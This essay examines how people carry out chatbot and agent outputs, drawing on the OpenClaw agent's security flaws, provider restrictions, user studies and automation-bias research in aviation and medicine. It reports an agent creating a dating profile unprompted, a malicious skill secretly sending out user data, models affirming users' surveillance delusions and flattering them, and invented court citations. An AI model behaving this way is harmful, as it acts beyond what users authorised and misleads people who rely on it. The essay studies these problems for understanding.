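In January 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw that let any website take control of a user's OpenClaw installation if the user clicked one malicious link. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April. That number depends partly on how many people were looking for flaws, and it doesn't measure how many users were harmed. *ASTELD* cites reports of more than 15,000 copies that attackers could reach over the internet and exploit through known flaws.

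Skills were another weak point. Cisco's security researchers demonstrated one that secretly sent the user's data elsewhere. In the registry, Xiong and Zhang found that 85% of the skills they could read mentioned at least one sensitive capability, such as running commands or using passwords. They also found that 78% of all listings had neither a star nor a comment. Three automatic scanners covered nearly the whole registry but disagreed about more than a third of the skills all three had scanned. Two people also reviewed a smaller set of skills, and the scanners caught between 22% and 61% of those the reviewers thought needed attention.

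Some problems involved no attacker. One user discovered that his agent had created a dating profile for him and was screening matches. Many others complained about cost. Ma and colleagues quote a user who was paying for "48 heartbeats a day", the number of checks a 30-minute timer produces. If each check carries all 33,000 characters of instructions, and a token is about four characters, the checks alone use about 400,000 tokens a day, even when the agent has nothing to do.

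One of the program's maintainers warned that it was too dangerous for people who couldn't use a command line. In March 2026, China's government restricted its use in state agencies and state-owned companies. In the same week, the Chinese technology company Tencent announced a set of products based on it.

Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, and a foundation took over OpenClaw. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reported that version 2.0 came out at the end of August with simpler installation and features for working together. Development continued in the autumn. For example, OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) added full backups. By then OpenClaw was one of many such programs, so a user who gave up on one could easily find another. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) had already compared seven similar wrappers in June.

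### What a provider can prevent

A company that wanted people to use its model only for answers could give it no tools, ban wrappers in its terms of use, close the accounts of customers who broke the rules, and refuse to release the model's weights (the trained numbers needed to run a copy).

If a provider gives a model no tools, the model can't send an email or delete a file by itself, even if an attacker tricks it into trying. This protects people who only want to chat, but it does little to stop someone who wants an agent, because a wrapper can act on commands the model writes in plain text, as Auto-GPT did, though less reliably. A provider could also remove the programming interface that lets other software send questions, but a determined user could still automate a web browser to type them into the chat page.

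Terms of use work best against businesses, which can't openly sell a product that depends on breaking a supplier's rules. Anthropic's treatment of OpenClaw in 2026 shows how such terms affect individuals. Many users had connected the program to a fixed-price monthly Claude subscription. From 4 April, Anthropic stopped letting subscriptions cover outside wrappers, so these users had to pay for what they used. In an email to customers, quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users*, the company said that such tools put "an outsized strain on our systems". The Next Web (2026) reported that some users' costs could rise by up to 50 times.

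The change did affect behaviour. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* calculated that its writer's assistant would now cost $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 a month, which he found unacceptable. But Ma and colleagues found that people who worried about costs usually switched to another subscription or to a program that cost less to run, and kept using agents.

Competition also limits how far a provider can restrict agent software. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic was bringing back support for outside wrappers, with a separate monthly credit, while OpenAI tried to attract its dissatisfied customers. Anthropic had changed what people paid to make agents out of Claude, but it had never tried to stop them, and anyone willing to pay could continue.

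To close accounts, a provider must first find the customers who break its rules. OpenClaw would be easy to detect in its standard form because its instructions begin by stating that the model is "running inside OpenClaw", but a user can delete that sentence. A very high number of requests would also reveal a busy agent, but an agent that runs every half hour sends no more messages than a person who chats a lot.

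Checking who customers are is difficult too. Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic has barred people in certain countries, including China, and companies controlled from those countries from using Claude. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* found that some users said they lost their accounts after verifying their identity with a Chinese passport, while others could still use Claude. Documents can at least partly establish where customers are and who owns them, but they can't show whether a person or a script will read the next answer.

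The other measures work only if the provider keeps the weights secret. As long as a model runs only on the provider's computers, the provider can see the requests, change the price and cut off a customer. Once it publishes the weights, it loses this control over people who run their own copies, and it can't take the weights back.

But secrecy protects only the provider's own model, and OpenClaw also works with models that users run themselves. Sebastian Raschka estimated in December 2026 that the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed ones. As long as open models keep catching up, someone who can't get a closed model to run as an agent can wait for an open one of similar ability. Large models need expensive hardware, but users can rent it from other companies.

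A provider can therefore make agents more expensive, delay the most capable ones and stop customers it identifies. These powers are useful against someone running a harmful agent on the best available model, but they don't let the provider guarantee that a model will only ever answer questions.

### Providers' own agents

Most large providers have not tried to limit their products to answering questions, because they sell agents themselves. OpenAI gradually added to ChatGPT the same features that programmers had built into their own wrappers: web browsing in 2023, memory between conversations in 2024 and scheduled tasks in January 2025. That month it also released Operator, an agent that clicks and types in a web browser, and it built this ability into ChatGPT in July 2025. In September 2026, it presented always-on agents called Dots, which look for ways to help without waiting for a request,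 according to ClawBeat's *The Battle to Be Your Personal AI Agent Is Here* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report. Meta has a rival product called Muse.

People who had signed up for a chatbot thus got an agent without installing a wrapper or switching providers. Using the new features was optional and no longer required programming skill.

Anthropic's subscription rules encouraged the same shift. Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, complained that his Claude subscription covered Anthropic's own agent products, such as Claude Code and Claude Cowork, while a competing program displayed a warning that using it would cost extra. The restriction steered customers from other companies' agents towards Anthropic's. This has some safety benefit, since a provider can build approval prompts and limits into its own wrapper and fix faults for all its users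 at once. It also gives the provider a financial interest in how much its customers delegate.

### How quickly organisations change

The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on organisational change than on what models can do. OpenClaw's history partly fits this view. The software had millions of reported users but no customers among the largest American companies, and China's government restricted its use in state bodies within months.

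Gwern also lists reasons for delay, including regulation, fear of rare disasters and the worry that many copies of a system could fail at once. He predicts the direction of the pressure but gives no date, so he and Kapoor's group disagree less than they might seem to.

Individuals, however, don't have to wait for an organisation to change. Scientific American's reporter had an agent installing software on his computer within two days of hearing about it. Employees can do the same at work without telling anyone. The UN University Campus Computing Centre mentions a security company that released a scanner to find copies of OpenClaw on its customers' computers, which suggests that some employers didn't know who was running it.

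Inside a company, the pace also depends on which change is needed. Connecting a model to old software, deciding who is responsible for its mistakes and retraining staff can take years, but removing a human check takes only one decision. The company in the reply example has already built its process around the model's drafts, so it could save 80% of the time as soon as a manager tells the employee to stop reading them.

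## People who carry out a chatbot's answers themselves

Many people ask a chat model a question, do what the answer says, report what happened and ask again. An employee who sends a model's drafts without reading them any more is doing something similar. In both cases the person does by hand what wrapper software would otherwise automate, so a provider can't prevent this by withholding tools from the model.

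### A repair session

Suppose a Linux laptop shows a warning that its disk is full, and its owner doesn't know why. He describes the warning to a chat model and, following its answer, pastes `df -h` into the terminal, the window for typed commands. The command lists each disk and how full it is. He copies the output, which shows a 100 GB disk with no space left, back into the chat.

The model's next command, `sudo du -h --max-depth=1 /var`, measures some folders that often grow too large. One of them, `/var/log`, takes up 58 GB. A third command, `ls -lhS /var/log`, shows that nearly all of this is a single file called `syslog`. The fourth, `sudo truncate -s 0 /var/log/syslog`, empties the file and prints nothing. Finally, the model has him run `df -h` again. The disk is now 42% full, and he closes the chat.

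The file was a log, where the computer records faults. It had grown so large because the disk was failing, and the system logged an error each time it couldn't read some data. The fourth command erased those messages. If the owner had first read the last few lines with `tail /var/log/syslog`, he could have pasted the repeated error into the chat, learned what it meant and copied his photographs to another drive.

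This is the same action loop as a wrapper's, but much slower. If the model takes 5 seconds to write a command, the computer takes 1 second to run it, and the owner takes 40 seconds to copy the text back and forth, the five commands take almost four minutes, compared with 30 seconds for a wrapper. The delay gives the owner time to notice something odd. It also limits how much the model can do through one person, although a popular model works through millions of people at once.

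He also has more power to refuse. Nothing happens unless he pastes the command, whereas the user of an automatic loop has to notice a problem and interrupt. The word `sudo` gives a command administrator's powers, and the computer usually asks for his password before the first such command, which gives him another chance to stop. But he needs a reason to refuse, and someone who can't read the commands can't tell that only the fourth one changes anything on the disk.

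His understanding falls somewhere between the two extremes. He sees every command and its output, while the user of an agent may see only a final message. If he asks what `truncate` does, he can learn from the model that the command will destroy the file's contents. But if the model's advice rests on a false assumption that the log is worthless, its explanation will probably repeat the mistake.

A person can also supply facts that a wrapper can't read from the machine, such as a clicking noise that began last week. But a person may leave out the important line of the output, whereas a wrapper returns all of it. Such omissions are a bigger problem when someone asks for advice about a quarrel, because the model gets only one side's account of how the last suggestion went.

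Software is taking over some of this manual work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) announced in August that ChatGPT Work, the company's agent product, could complete tasks on some websites that require a login. It can't take a pill for someone or talk to their sister in person, so people will probably keep carrying out that kind of advice themselves.

### How much chatbot use is asking

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) sorts messages to ChatGPT into "asking" (seeking information or clarification), "doing" (wanting ChatGPT to produce an output or perform a task) and "expressing" (sharing views or feelings without wanting either). In 2025, 49% of messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Among work messages, 56% were doing.

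People still use ChatGPT differently at work than in private life. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported in August that people were more than twice as likely to use it for doing at work as outside work, where asking was still the largest category. Work accounted for 32.2% of ChatGPT requests in September 2026, down from 51.6% in July 2024 (Rijo, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, 2026). Asking is therefore probably still the most common use overall.

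These labels describe the request, not what the user does afterwards. The laptop owner's first message would probably count as asking, although he went on to run every command. A request for a draft email counts as doing, although the user still has to send it. A high share of asking messages therefore does not show that people are only gathering information.

The topics of requests give a better idea of how much output people could carry out or forward unchanged. Rijo's *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 28.1% of requests were for practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring and health questions, and 21.4% were for writing. In the United States, making decisions was the most common work use, at 21.6% of work requests. Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of work use in a year. A language model sorts the requests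 in a sample of a million messages a month, which excludes company accounts and OpenAI's coding agent.

Anthropic classifies conversations by how closely the user works with the model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* reported that in November 2025, users worked alongside Claude in 52% of conversations and gave it more hands-off instructions in 45%. These figures are weaker evidence of oversight than the headline suggests, because a chat record can't show whether somebody checked the result afterwards.

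### Signs of lost control in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched real conversations with Claude for signs that people were handing over too much to it. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their values, or their actions don't fit those values.

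One example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A model might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might lead her to rank economic needs above wildlife when she doesn't really hold that view. Or she might be short of time and submit a public comment drafted by the model that misstates her position.

A chat record rarely reveals a person's deeper values, so the researchers mainly measured potential, or whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to one of these distortions. For actions, "moderate" describes a user who regularly hands over significant decisions, and "severe" one who hands over many decisions in different areas of life. They called a distortion "actualized" if the user's messages showed signs that it had happened, such as regret over a message already sent.

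The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest and checked for signs of actualization wherever it found moderate or severe potential. The software then grouped similar conversations and summarized each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading users' chats.

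The table combines rates of potential from Anthropic's summary of the study with rates of actualization calculated from Sharma and colleagues' percentages.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
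| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

One group of conversations closely resembles the laptop repair session, except that users wanted help messaging a romantic interest. Over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, Claude wrote complete messages for the user to send, including emojis, and said how many hours to wait. Users appeared to send the messages with little or no change and immediately returned for the next instruction.

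In a group of about 50 conversations, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately, saying "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", according to the summary. Some messages made conflicts worse or led the recipient to block the user.

In another group of about 50, users came to believe elaborate theories, for example that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them. Claude had supported these beliefs, and the users appeared to act on them by ending relationships, sending confrontational messages or preparing public announcements. Most still held the beliefs and expressed no regret.

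Users' ratings fit this difference. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average. Approval was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. A company that trained its model on such ratings would therefore get little warning that users were adopting false beliefs.

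Sharma and colleagues could see only single conversations, so their actualized cases leave out anyone who regretted a message but never told Claude. They therefore regard their rates as probable lower bounds, which assumes few false positives. Claude Opus 4.5 found moderate or severe potential for distorted actions in about 13,000 conversations and signs of actualization in roughly 270, or 2%. If it had wrongly flagged 1% of the 13,000 as actualized, about half of the 270 cases would be errors. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but on a four-level scale, it could still have confused moderate with severe.

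The figures also don't measure how often people carry out Claude's answers. They would leave out the laptop owner, because the study treats help with technical tasks as harmless to a person's control over their actions. The study covers only one company's consumer product, and it can't compare users with similar people who never asked Claude.

### Whether people follow the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, with 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population. Participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, they reported whether they had followed its advice and answered questions about their well-being.

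Of the people who had discussed a personal problem with the chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group, where the chatbot also made suggestions. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. The rate was above 60% even when another model rated the suggested action as hard to reverse, time-consuming or likely to have serious consequences.

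The advice brought no lasting benefit compared with chatting about hobbies. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group straight after the conversation, but the difference disappeared by the follow-up. Those who followed advice reported greater improvements in well-being than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely to follow advice and to feel better.

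The 75.6% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. Participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, and some would have gone for a walk or updated their CV anyway. The trial had no group without a chatbot to show how many. Before participants saw the replies, software replaced the 0.09% that were potentially harmful, so the trial can't show whether people would have rejected bad advice.

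Other experiments suggest that people are easily influenced by advice that takes their side. Stanford University (2026) described tests in which models endorsed the user's position 49% more often than people did. More than 2,400 participants then discussed personal conflicts with flattering or less flattering models. Those who got flattering replies were less likely to say they should apologise or change their behaviour, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. The experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, not what they did. In the British trial, flattery was also associated with people following more advice, but a broader measure of the model's eagerness to please was not.

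Sometimes the user needs another person to act on the chatbot's advice, and that person may resist it. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field experiment that gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before they saw a doctor. The doctors prescribed less for these patients and ordered more tests. Nearly all of the change came from doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input, while those who emphasised their own authority hardly changed.

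It is unclear whether the patients were better off. Fewer prescriptions are an improvement if doctors had been prescribing too much. But patients with the chatbot were less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. The surveys were small, though, and some of these estimates are imprecise.

### Court filings with invented citations

Most text that people forward without checking leaves no public record. Court filings do, and the judge and the opposing side can look up every case cited in them. A chat model can invent cases that look real, with a case number and the initials of an actual judge. Cronkite News (2025) described an Arizona brief in which the judge found 12 of the 19 cited cases "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". Searching for a case by name takes a few minutes, so a citation to a nonexistent case is strong evidence that nobody checked it.

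Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects court decisions about such filings. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026).

A filing normally enters the database only if someone notices the invented material, a court addresses it in a decision, and Charlotin or a contributor finds that decision. Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* notes that the database can't be definitive because it is crowd-sourced. Charlotin says it doesn't cover all fake citations or all AI use in court filings.

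The count therefore can't be turned into a rate. Roughly,

number of listed cases = N × e × d,

where N is the number of filings with AI-written text that nobody checked, e is the share of these that contain invented material, and d is the share of those that end up in the database. If e × d were 10%, the 2,184 cases would imply about 22,000 unchecked filings. If it were 0.1%, they would imply about 2.2 million. Nobody knows which is closer. A rate would also require the number of filings whose authors used AI and did check its work.

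The list omits lawyers who didn't check their citations but happened to get correct ones, and better models would shorten it even if nobody checked more often. Its growth is just as hard to interpret, because it could come from more use of AI, more suspicious judges or more contributors. The list does show that some people forward text unchecked even when their professional reputation is at stake. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University points out that lawyers continue to do so despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. An official who pastes a chatbot's answer into a decision may have no opposing lawyer to catch any mistakes.

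### When following advice is reasonable

Following a chatbot's advice is often sensible. People take prescribed medicine without reading the trials behind it, and they follow directions from navigation programs. The laptop owner knew nothing about Linux and would probably have done worse by guessing. Checking also takes time, and it may not catch enough mistakes to justify that time.

Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They don't count deference in itself as disempowerment, and they say someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS has lost a skill but no control. A patient who doesn't check a prescription is relying on other people to have checked the doctor. Sharma and colleagues observe that medicine requires training in ethics because doctors have considerable power over patients' choices.

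Whether people who trust a chatbot this way keep control depends partly on whether something could stop a bad answer, though they don't need to check every step. The laptop owner ran `df -h` again, which would have shown him if the command had failed to free any space, but he had no check that would have caught the loss of the error messages. The lawyers could easily have checked the answers they were given, but they didn't.

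It also matters whether the person considered alternatives, such as a friend's advice, to compare with the chatbot's answer. In the experiment in *Tailored to you* (2026), people who had spent a week asking a chatbot for advice were more comfortable asking it than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Users of two versions of the chatbot also became less comfortable asking people, though users of a version personalised with survey answers did not. Those who became less comfortable may consult fewer people and so hear fewer alternatives, but the experiment measured only comfort.

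The goal may be the person's own, or it may come partly from the conversation. The laptop owner wanted more disk space before he opened the chat, and the model only supplied the means. People who sent Claude's messages to a former partner may also have had their own goal, but some felt afterwards that the words weren't theirs. The users who confronted imagined conspirators are a more serious case. They often brought the first suspicion, but the conversation helped turn it into something to act on. The model could have had this effect by agreeing too readily, without any goal of its own.

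Even when users have good reason to trust a model that can't act, following its answers without checking them removes the protection people expect from such a model. If the laptop owner would paste any command he was given, he adds as little safety as the hurried user who deleted every email on her list. To measure how much safety a person adds, researchers have to give people wrong answers and count how many act on them, as studies of automation bias do. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself.

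## How often people follow wrong advice from a machine

Relying on a machine's advice can lead to two kinds of mistake, both of which are included in automation bias. If a model lists email 57, the one with the warranty, for deletion, and the mailbox's owner deletes it without looking, she makes an error of commission by following wrong advice. If the model instead marks the messages worth keeping but fails to mark email 57, and she deletes everything without a mark, she makes an error of omission because she missed something the machine didn't point out.

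*Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, described automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This shortcut saves effort and usually leads to the right answer. Researchers can't measure the bias while the machine is right, so they plant errors, for example by hiding a dangerous command in a coding session.

### Simulated cockpits

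Research on automation bias began in aviation, where computers had taken over much of the work of navigating and watching for faults. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an experiment in which pilots flew a simulator with displays like those of a Boeing 747-400. The warning system announced an engine fire that didn't exist. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire.

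Aviation Today suggests the pilots may have doubted themselves more than they trusted the computer. A pilot who hasn't followed events closely may assume he missed something. Shutting down an engine is also a cautious response to a possible fire, so this result alone doesn't show that pilots would obey any message.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five studies, describes a more informative experiment with 80 students. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction for 6. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map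 were always accurate.

On average, students with the aid followed 3.9 of the 6 wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. Students with the aid also missed 2.4 of the 6 unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students who had no aid and had to watch the gauges throughout.

Students followed the aid's wrong advice even though they didn't think it was nearly perfect. They estimated that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, while the actual figure was 94%. They followed the instructions more often than their estimate justified, when a glance at the gauges would have shown them whether each one was right.

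In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed an explanation based on attention. A person with several things to do pays less attention to whatever a reliable machine is handling. This leads to errors of omission, because nobody is watching the gauge when the machine fails to report a problem. Some people make errors of commission because they don't check the other instruments. Others check them but give more weight to the machine, or look straight at the contradicting gauge without taking in what it shows. In this last case, a record of eye movements or mouse clicks would make it look as if the person had checked properly.

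Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that instructions and training don't prevent it. Their account fits most of what the students did, since the joystick needed constant attention. But students with the aid followed the target no better than those without it, so any attention they took away from the gauges didn't measurably improve their tracking.

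Researchers later found the same errors in medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the clinical studies Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed in 2012, clinicians gave up a right answer for a computer's wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. It also cites a meta-analysis in which wrong computer advice made a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely. If doctors would otherwise make 20 mistakes in 100 cases, they would make about 25 with the wrong advice.

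### Calculating the effect on errors

These percentages are hard to compare with the students' results, because a figure such as 6% depends on how often the computer was wrong in the first place. A simple formula separates the causes:

error rate with advice = w × a + (1 − w) × r.

Here w is the share of cases in which the machine is wrong, a is the share of those cases in which the person ends up wrong too, and r is the share of cases with right advice in which the person still gets the answer wrong, for example by rejecting the advice. Advice reduces errors if this total is lower than the person's error rate when working alone.

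Skitka's figures are complete enough to use in the formula. The table shows the average number of mistakes per student. When the aid failed to announce an event, any response counted as noticing the event.

| What the aid did | Events | Mistakes with the aid | Mistakes without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 4.97 | 16.15 |
| Failed to announce it | 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
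| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 3.92 | About 0 |
| All events | 100 | 11.33 | 16.32 |

The aid was wrong on 12 events out of 100, so w is 0.12. Students with the aid made 6.36 mistakes on those 12 events, so a is 0.53, and 4.97 mistakes on the other 88, so r is about 0.056. The formula gives an error rate of 11.3%, compared with 16.3% for students without the aid. Students with the aid therefore made almost a third fewer mistakes, although they caught fewer than half of the aid's errors.

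This benefit depends on the aid being right most of the time. If a and r stayed the same, students would do better without the aid once it was wrong on more than about 23% of events. But a would probably change, since people may become more careful with an aid that often fails.

The average also doesn't show that the source of mistakes changed. Of the 11.33 mistakes that remained with the aid, more than half (6.36) were ones that the aid had led students into. The aid is still worth using if its errors are random and no worse than the students' own. It may not be if its errors all favour the same side, or occur where a mistake does the most damage. For anyone who hopes that users will catch an answering model's mistakes, a matters more than the total, because 1 − a is the share of the model's mistakes that users stop.

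The machine's error rate can also differ between groups of cases. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* quotes an editorial by Rohan Khera and colleagues, who point out that deferring to a model may benefit the patients it handles well and harm those it handles badly.

Some public agencies count how often people override a machine, but you can't calculate a or r from that count. A low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything or that the machine is rarely wrong.

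### Specialists reading images and heart sounds

Some of the largest effects come from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

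When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The setting may have made the effect larger than it would be in a clinic, because the suggestions were simulated and neighbouring categories on the rating scale are easy to confuse.

The effect was much smaller when Rosbach and colleagues used a real AI program. They asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they had the specialists assess the same images again with the program's estimates in front of them. An answer counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum needed for one kind of DNA test.

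In the 560 assisted assessments, specialists switched to the program's side of the 25% threshold 67 times. In 38 cases, wrong advice overturned a right judgment, and in 29, right advice corrected a wrong one. By this measure, following the program did slightly more harm than good. Yet their estimates became more accurate on average. Without time pressure, the average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points. Both results can be true because most improvements don't cross the threshold, while a small shift, such as from 27% to 23%, does.

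The 38 overturned judgments are 7% of the 560 assisted assessments. The rate at which specialists accepted wrong advice must be higher, because the 560 include cases where the program was right and cases where the specialist was already wrong. But chance may explain some of the 38, since people's estimates vary from one session to the next even without advice, and no group repeated the task unaided.

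Half of the assessments had a ten-second limit. Specialists abandoned a right judgment equally often with and without the limit, in 19 of 280 cases each. When they did, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 points without it. They also gave the program's estimates more weight when time was short. Specialists with more experience gave the program's estimates less weight.

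In both experiments the quality of the advice stayed the same, but a machine that people have learned to trust can also break. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice such a failure. In the study, 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI classifier. The paper describes all 48 as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Participants learned at the start that the classifier had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. During the experiment it was right 90% of the time for the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%. For the last ten it was always wrong, and the picture of each sound came from a different recording, which was another sign of failure.

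Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the classifier was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right only when they contradicted it. In the other 42% of cases, they gave the same wrong answer as the classifier.

Participants would have made some, but not all, of those mistakes without the classifier. Half of them had to classify each sound by themselves before seeing the classifier's answer, and their unaided accuracy didn't decline significantly. From the second block on, participants did worse with the classifier than without it. They also did worse than the classifier in the first block, when it was still working well.

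After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the classifier had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes. Their confidence in their own judgment fell sooner than their trust in the classifier, even though their unaided accuracy hadn't fallen. Aviation Today suspected similar self-doubt in pilots.

The trial compressed a breakdown that might take months into 40 recordings, and participants had no patient to examine, so they had fewer ways to notice that something was wrong. Evidence from actual care is less alarming than the mammography result, but still serious. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the computer readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In 10% of cases, patients received drugs they didn't need.

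### Physicians using language models

A language model can give fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis, which might make the mistake harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 that tested this. The 44 participating physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

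Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some with planted errors scored 73.3%. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the three altered cases, the second group still chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of those, because 62% and 90.5% average out to about 76.1%.

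So most physicians probably resisted most of the planted errors, or never consulted the recommendations that contained them. But physicians got about 29 fewer diagnoses right per 100 altered cases, even though using the recommendations was optional. The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether a model that is wrong half the time is worse than no model.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' answers before and after they saw advice from CORA, a language model that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers with links to its sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw CORA's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could change their own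 answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The advice corrected 110 wrong answers, while 23 right answers became wrong. The paper's figures also make it possible to sort all 736 decisions by who was right at the start:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 61 |
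| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 44 |
| All | | 736 | 128 |

When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases, or 35%. Physicians rejected right advice at about the same rate, keeping a wrong answer in 61 of 171 cases, or 36%.

Because CORA was usually right, this stubbornness caused more mistakes than it prevented. Physicians defended a right answer against wrong advice 31 times and a wrong answer against right advice 61 times. If they had always copied CORA, they would have made 92 mistakes instead of 128, but any fault in CORA would have gone straight into their decisions. When a model is accurate, people get the best average result by always copying it, which leaves them with no influence on the decision.

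The last row of the table shows a limit that applies to any reviewer. In 44 cases, the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, and no physician found the right answer after seeing CORA's. The physicians lacked the knowledge to catch the mistake, so being more willing to disagree wouldn't have helped.

### When people catch mistakes, and when they reject good advice

Whether people catch an AI's mistake depends a good deal on the kind of mistake. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves and included several kinds of error. Workers caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of numbers copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting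 them required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure.

No group did the task without suggestions, so the low figure may reflect inability as much as bias. Workers were also bad at recognising a right answer that depended on the same sort of knowledge. For one table, the suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know two ways of measuring emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of workers accepted it.

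The evidence is mixed on whether experts follow wrong advice less often. They should if knowledge helps, at least on tasks they do every day. Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment, and experienced pathologists relied less on the program. But Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference with heart sounds. Few of their participants were heart specialists, and participants rated their own skill at listening to hearts 3 out of 5 on average, so the trial is weak evidence about cardiologists.

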